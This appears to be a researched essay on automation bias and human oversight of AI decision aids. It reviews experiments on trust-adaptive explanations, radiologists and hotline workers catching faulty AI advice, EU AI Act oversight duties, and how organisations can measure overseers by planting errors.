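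When the AI did not recommend the best medicine, people gave the same answer as the AI in 48% of cases if its advice appeared with the question, but in only 14% if they answered before seeing the advice. Nobody who answered first switched to a second-best or wrong recommendation, so in that 14% of cases they must have chosen the same medicine before seeing the advice.

Some people who answered before seeing the AI's advice still switched to the best medicine when the AI recommended it. Overall, people who answered first were 9 points more accurate than without the AI, and 17 points more accurate on hard questions. People who saw the advice immediately were no more accurate than without it, but they took 13 seconds less per question than when working alone, while people who answered first took 9 seconds more.

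The task made it easy to use advice well, because people could check any recommendation against the rules on the screen. The pilot studies had only 15 to 20 people each, and Swaroop and colleagues report no significance tests. They warn that answering first may make people ignore correct advice as well as wrong advice. They cite a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. In the combined results of the 2022 image-classification experiment, answering first was also associated with less reliance and lower accuracy.

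Answering first can raise or lower people's accuracy, depending on how often the algorithm is right. Suppose that, when people disagree with an algorithm, answering first reduces the share of wrong advice they follow from 60% to 40% and the share of right advice they follow from 80% to 70%. If they are right 70% of the time on their own and their errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, their accuracy would rise by about 4.7 points with an algorithm that is right 55% of the time, but fall by about half a point with one that is right 85% of the time. An organization might still accept that loss if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

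There is some evidence that people need time to judge advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without a time limit who opened the chat followed 80.3% of right advice and 74.6% of wrong advice. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed 67.4% of right advice and 72.3% of wrong advice. The limit seems to have removed their slight tendency to follow right advice more often than wrong advice, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Imposing a wait may also not have the same effect as removing a time limit, because people who have already made up their minds may not use the extra time.

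### Interventions that depend on the user's trust

Making everyone stop before every decision is slow, and it may discourage people who already rely on the AI too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested interventions that depend on the user's current trust in the AI. The AI gives reasons for its answer when trust is low, and either gives reasons the answer might be wrong or makes the user wait when trust is high.

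Most of their experiments used a simulated AI, so that they could control its accuracy. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for patients described by their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. For each case, they

1. gave their own answer
2. saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer
3. learned the right answer
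4. rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

If the rating was below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences in the next case, and the user had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If it was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons for doubt in the next case. In a separate experiment, people with high trust saw no reasons for doubt but had to wait 10 seconds before deciding.

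The researchers first showed that trust predicted reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Showing people supporting explanations when their trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task and the AI, and raised final accuracy in those cases by 10–19%. Giving them reasons for doubt when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised final accuracy in those cases by 8–20%. Forcing them to wait when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" made little difference when trust was low.

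The researchers then tried the method on 60 people answering science questions with advice from a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Half of them always got the same kind of advice, and the other half got advice adjusted to their trust. The table covers the cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

| | Same kind of advice | Advice adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
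| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two error rates, low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy, low and high trust together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points, since this gap equals 100% minus the sum of the two error rates. In the experiments with the simulated AI, that sum also fell for each kind of explanation separately, so people were getting better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as accepting more advice when their trust was low and less when it was high.

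This result is more encouraging for explanations than those of most earlier experiments. Timing may be one reason. Supporting explanations helped less when Srinivasan and Thomason showed them in every case, and doctors became less accurate. The 15-second wait may also have helped by giving people time to examine the advice as well as read the explanation.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each group had only 20 to 30 people, and those who often reported low trust contributed more cases to the low-trust results. The intervention could also change people's later trust. The low-trust cases in the two groups may therefore have come from different kinds of people, despite random assignment.

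### Whether high trust is a sign of error

To use this method, a designer needs to know the user's trust before each case. In the experiments, people reported it after every case, which would be tedious in a busy clinic. Anyone who wanted to avoid the wait could also falsely report a trust of 8. And people in the experiments rated their trust after getting immediate feedback, which people seldom get at work.

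Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust in an AI without asking them how much they trusted it. They tested five methods that used information such as the AI's recent accuracy and its confidence. On new data, the estimates correlated with the trust people reported at 0.25 to 0.51. When detecting moments of low or high trust, no method did much better than finding half of them and being wrong about half of those it flagged. The methods also relied on knowing whether the AI had been right, so they would be harder to use where nobody knows the answer yet.

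Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the AI's next answer is wrong. The simulated AI's errors depended on a random draw for each case, so it was just as likely to be wrong when trust was high as when it was low. But a person with high trust is likely to accept an error if there is one. Shaw and Nave found the same connection when comparing people. In their first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher.

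High trust can also be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that it may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. The more accurate version of the simulated AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for members of the public and 74% for doctors working on their own. When an AI is about as accurate as its users, both very high and very low trust are hard to justify.

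If people's trust already reflects an algorithm's quality, the method could make their decisions worse. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own. They follow 90% of the advice from an algorithm that is right 95% of the time, and 30% of the advice from one that is right 55% of the time. Reasons for doubt then lower their reliance on the good algorithm to 80%, and supporting explanations raise their reliance on the poor one to 50%. If they can't tell which answers are right, their accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points with the good algorithm and by 3 points with the poor one. They could avoid these losses only if the explanations also helped them judge individual answers, as the explanations seem to have done in the experiments.

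A designer could instead intervene when an answer is likely to be wrong. The Llama experiment did this to some extent, perhaps unintentionally. The model attempted each question ten times, and users with high trust saw an argument for the other answer only if at least one attempt had reached it.

Swaroop and colleagues cite a more direct example. In 2022, Noti and Chen trained a program to show an AI's recommendations only when the AI was likely to be right, and people's decisions improved. A similar program could determine when to make users stop and check. It would need past cases with known answers, but users wouldn't have to report their trust. Measuring trust could still help identify which users to slow down, because a doubtful answer does the most harm when the user is about to accept it.

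## What general trust-building does to human oversight

An employer who worries that staff keep overruling a good system may try to build trust in it with a training day, success stories from other sites, and a message from the director that the system deserves more confidence. Such a campaign makes staff more willing to accept every answer, but it doesn't help them see which answers are doubtful.

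### Fewer errors overall, but more of the AI's errors uncaught

A decision-maker who takes advice wants as many right answers as possible and doesn't care whether a wrong one came from the AI or from herself. An overseer has the narrower job of catching the AI's errors without overturning too many of its correct answers.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and overseers correct every error they catch. Before a trust campaign, they catch 40% of the errors and wrongly override 10% of the correct answers. Afterwards, they catch 25% and wrongly override 4%. The table also shows what would happen if they accepted every answer.

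| Per 1,000 cases | Before the campaign | After the campaign | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 20 | 12.5 | 0 |
| AI errors uncaught | 30 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Correct answers wrongly overridden | 95 | 38 | 0 |
| Total errors | 125 | 75.5 | 50 |

The campaign cuts total errors in the final decisions by 40%, so it succeeds by the usual measure, the accuracy of those decisions. But the overseers now accept a quarter more of the AI's errors. They have become more willing to accept the AI's answers, but are only about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ is 1.03 before the campaign and 1.08 after it).

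The campaign prevents 57 wrong overrides and lets through 7.5 more AI errors. It is the best option only if an uncaught error does between about three and 7.6 times as much harm as a wrong override. If the ratio is higher, the campaign does net harm. If it is lower, the organization would do better to drop the overseers and accept every answer.

Whether a ratio of 7.6 is high depends on what happens after an override. If the case only goes to a colleague for a second look, a wrong override wastes perhaps twenty minutes, and an uncaught error that denies someone treatment does far more than 7.6 times as much harm. If the override is final, a wrong one can do as much harm as an uncaught error.

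### When more trust is the right remedy

There is a good case for promoting trust when the AI is clearly more accurate than the people who check it. By the break-even rule, more reliance then improves accuracy even if people can't tell which answers are wrong. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI about 80%. At those rates, every extra 10 percentage points of undiscerning reliance would add 2 percentage points of accuracy.

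People often waste such an advantage. According to an In-Mind article, when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The article's examples include baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. It suggests that people feel a need to contribute and underestimate how good these systems are, even when they have seen the statistics.

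*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial didn't measure why access helped the doctors so little. They may have dismissed good suggestions, or they may have asked poor questions, a problem more trust would not fix.

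Refusing to use a good system can also harm patients. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared ways of organizing screening and did not test whether radiologists should trust the AI more. But a clinic that rejected a system like this out of distrust would find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened.

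Some errors do more harm than others, which can also be a reason to encourage trust. If an AI correctly flags a tumor and a radiologist dismisses the flag, the patient goes without treatment, just as she would if the radiologist had accepted a false all-clear. When missed tumors do more harm than false alarms, an organization has reason to promote trust in the AI's flags, but not in its all-clears.

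Organizations can have good reason to build general trust in an AI even if employees can't yet tell when it is wrong. Trust campaigns are cheap, and several of the remedies that try to teach discernment have weak or mixed results. An organization that has tested its AI on thousands of its own cases also has better evidence of the system's quality than any employee who has watched it handle twenty. If the test shows that the AI is far more accurate than the staff, and that neither kind of error is much worse than the other, it would be wrong to wait until everyone can spot the exceptions before encouraging staff to trust it.

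### Varying quality

This argument requires the AI to be good wherever people hear the message. In the example, the campaign prevents wrong overrides on 6% of the correct answers and lets through 15% of the wrong ones, so the cost ratio at which it breaks even is

break-even ratio = 0.4 × (correct answers / wrong answers)

This gives 7.6 for an AI that is right 95% of the time and 1.6 for one that is right 80% of the time.

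Suppose a hospital group runs the campaign everywhere and counts an uncaught error as five times as bad as a wrong override. At a hospital where the AI is right 95% of the time, the campaign prevents harm equivalent to 19.5 wrong overrides per 1,000 cases. At one where the AI is right 80% of the time, it adds harm equivalent to 102. The added harm at one such hospital cancels the gains at five of the better ones. The staff there might notice that the AI is worse and resist the message, but people are bad at noticing such differences without clear feedback.

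Real systems vary this much, and the people who use them may not find out. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not easily have discovered this because they see alerts one patient at a time. A campaign to make them trust the alerts would have tended to reduce any doubts they had.

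An algorithm's quality can also differ between groups of patients at one site. Another algorithm in the review used past spending on a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm selected too few of them for extra help. When researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Staff who trusted the original algorithm more would have followed its biased selections more often, and good average accuracy would not have revealed the bias.

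Trust in one system can also carry over to its replacement. People told that "our AI is reliable" could apply that message to the next product with the same screen and logo. This is plausible but hard to quantify. If the systems in the two-hospital example were used one after the other, staff who had learned to accept the 95% system's answers could treat the 80% system's answers the same way.

Relying on an AI may also weaken the skills an overseer needs. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics adopted an AI detector and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study only compared two periods, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If relying on the AI caused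 it, an overseer who follows the AI more this year may be able to catch less next year.

### Call workers who overrode a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence on overseers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

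For more than a year, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see. Most of the displayed scores were the same as the corrected ones or close to them, but some were far off.

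Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled wrongly. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory about as often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

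The workers relied on the tool's score to some extent, and less when it was wrong. After the county introduced the tool, the share of cases meeting the mandatory threshold that led to an investigation rose from 58% to 71%. The overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many cases as it could. The investigations also became better targeted, as the share that led the agency to open a case for the family rose from 18% to 21%.

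De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had their own information. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were still correct in the county's system. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. By contrast, participants in Sele and Chugunova's student-score experiment saw only the facts the model used, and they did not pick out its largest errors. It is unclear whether workers hired after 2016, who have never decided without a score, would do as well as the earlier workers.

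These results are limited as evidence that workers catch errors. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Some recalculated scores may also reflect facts that emerged after the call, such as a change in the suspected perpetrator, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to matter less than the fault itself. The workers also still investigated more than half of the cases that were given the mandatory label by mistake. With a fixed number of investigations, each of these may have replaced an investigation of a family who needed it more.

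Hotline workers screened out 43% of the mislabelled cases because they doubted the labels, and this protected those families from a fault that nobody had yet noticed. If the workers had obeyed every mandatory label, they would have investigated these cases too. Nobody at the hotline tested a trust campaign, but one would have put that protection at risk.

### Judging before or after the AI

Overseers often see the AI's answer first and then click to confirm or change it. Officials in Catalonia use such a system, RisCanvi, to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The low reoffending rate doesn't show that the other ratings were wrong, since a high-risk prisoner may not reoffend, but careful reviewers would probably disagree more often.

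Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, imitated this procedure to test whether judging first helps. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first. All could choose a high, medium or low probability.

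The table shows the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong. The last row follows from the other figures because medium was the only remaining choice.

| | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Changed it to medium | 46.1% | 43.2% |

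People who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating were much more accurate at first. After they saw it, 17 fewer of the 74 had the right answer, and their remaining lead over the other group could be due to chance. Few people accepted the wrong rating outright. Far more settled on medium, a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. An organization that counted only the people who accepted the wrong rating would have missed most of the lost accuracy. The wording may explain part of the shift, since people were asked to modify the AI's rating instead of judging the case afresh.

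A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. The AI's ratings were wrong in three of the cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the guilt of apparently innocent defendants at 18, compared with 28 among people who had already seen its wrong rating. But after seeing the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group got all three wrongly rated cases right.

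Asking overseers to record their judgment before they see the AI's answer produces a good independent judgment, but showing them the answer afterwards can make that judgment worse. Agudo and colleagues suggest that one person judge the case, the AI give a second opinion, and another person settle any disagreement. This would preserve the first judgment, but the person settling the disagreement would see the AI's answer and might also lean towards it.

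### Radiologists who follow wrong suggestions

Professional skill only partly protects overseers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

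| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Starting with ten correct suggestions worked rather like a campaign to build trust in the system. The system was right on 70% of the later mammograms, and a system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. Radiologists who recognized that the first ten suggestions were correct therefore had good reason to expect the later ones to be more accurate than they were.

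But the experiment can't show that the accurate start misled them, because all the radiologists saw it. It also can't show how many of their mistakes came from the AI. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without the AI. If some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also hard to read, the radiologists would have made some of these mistakes anyway.

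Two smaller experiments did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without an AI that looked for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. The AI sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with these false alarms unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The most experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect on the most experienced readers.

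The other experiment concerned cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Sánchez reports that ten British breast-screening readers detected 71% of these cancers when they read alone and 39% with the AI. Such misses are more worrying for an overseer than false alarms, because the reader has no flagged spot to inspect and no sign that anything needs checking.

Changing radiologists' attitudes to AI may have little effect on how much they rely on its incorrect suggestions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study, primed some radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms. When radiologists consulted a correct suggestion, they made the correct diagnosis 78% of the time. When they consulted an incorrect suggestion, they made an incorrect diagnosis 72% of the time. The size of their errors did not differ significantly between the groups. A pilot study could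 easily miss a real effect, so this is only weak evidence that talking to people about AI makes no difference.

### Overseers who don't know the answer

The call workers and radiologists could at least form their own views. As AI systems take on harder work, more overseers will have to evaluate answers they couldn't have produced. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest.

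An overseer who defers to the model unless she already knows the answer improves the combined score without really scrutinizing the model. She catches errors only on questions she can already answer, and a more capable model will make fewer of its errors on those questions. Eventually she approves nearly all of the remaining errors because she can't judge them. In new experiments, Recchia and colleagues also found that people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Some had taken a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation.

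General trust-building makes people more inclined to defer to a system when they can't judge its answers. They have to go by the system's reputation, which a trust-building campaign improves. The lay participants in the dermatology study were in much the same position. They accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, when it gave fluent explanations.

### What European law asks of overseers

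The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or that banks use to assess credit. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires the company that supplies the system to enable overseers to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may accept the system's output automatically or too readily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

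*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this last duty requires awareness of the bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it, so a provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. The paper argues that courts and regulators should read it as a duty to take measures that work. The duty also falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. It should at least extend to the organization that uses the system, which controls workload, time pressure and training, because these also affect over-reliance. That organization also controls any campaign to build trust in the system, which could undo the awareness the provider has created.

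Awareness may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less well than those who received it without errors. The course didn't fully protect them, though it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

A warning about over-reliance can also be as indiscriminate as a message to trust. If it reversed the effect of the campaign in the example, overseers would catch 7.5 more errors but wrongly override 57 more correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that because the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, providers might design systems that make overseers too doubtful. One could defend this as a choice to tolerate human mistakes so that machines don't make the decisions. But some of the harm would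 fall on the people affected when correct decisions are overturned.

The Act does require actual checking for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose two overseers with the habits that the campaign produced check each answer, and either can reject it. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 44% of the AI's errors and wrongly reject 8% of its correct answers. They would catch more errors and wrongly reject fewer correct answers than a single overseer from before the campaign. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people who have seen the same AI answer and heard the same message will tend to miss the same errors.

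These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. There is still time for the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and users of the systems accountable, as Laux and Ruschemeier want.

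### What to measure before promoting trust

An organization can't tell from its override rate whether its overseers should trust the AI more. In the example, they override 11.5% of the AI's answers before the campaign and 5.05% after it. The second figure nearly matches the AI's 5% error rate, but three-quarters of those overrides reject correct answers, and three-quarters of the AI's errors go uncorrected. The share of overrides that are justified is also misleading, because it rises from 17% to 25% even though overseers catch fewer errors. Sánchez proposes monitoring override rates as a safety indicator, along with testing how clinicians perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the idea. A sudden drop in overrides could be a useful warning, but it can't show whether overseers are rejecting the right answers.

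The more direct method is to plant errors. The organization inserts cases with known answers into the normal work, gives some of them a wrong AI answer, and counts how many of these errors the overseers catch. It also has to include correct AI answers, as Peh and colleagues do, and count how many of those the overseers override. Someone must intercept the planted cases before anybody acts on them. The test should record the final decision as well as whether the overseer accepted the AI's answer, because a partial correction can leave much of an error in place, as it did when Agudo's participants chose "medium".

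Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Absurd answers are easy to catch and would make overseers seem better at catching errors than they are. The test should include missing alarms as well as false ones, and errors of the kind the AI has made at that site. Errors should also be fairly rare, because overseers may behave differently when 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, than when they meet an error once in a hundred cases.

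The test needs about 150 errors before the campaign and 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 25%, and more if the overseers differ a lot in skill. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the organization would have to establish the right answer in about 6,000 ordinary cases to find those 300 errors. Planting errors is quicker. A hospital group or government agency could also pool results from several offices, provided that it checks each office separately for signs of trouble.

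Whether more trust would help also depends on how accurate the AI is on the organization's own cases, how accurate the staff are without it, and how much worse an uncaught error is than a wrong override. The organization should work out the first two separately for each site and each group the decisions affect. The third is a judgment about harm, which managers should make before they see the results so that they can't choose a ratio that suits the campaign.

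With these figures, the organization can try the campaign on a randomly chosen half of its overseers and compare their catch rates and wrong overrides with the other half's. It should not extend the campaign to everyone if the extra uncaught errors, multiplied by the cost ratio, exceed the wrong overrides the campaign prevents. A favorable result applies only to that version of the AI and that mix of cases, so the organization should plant errors again whenever the developer replaces the model.
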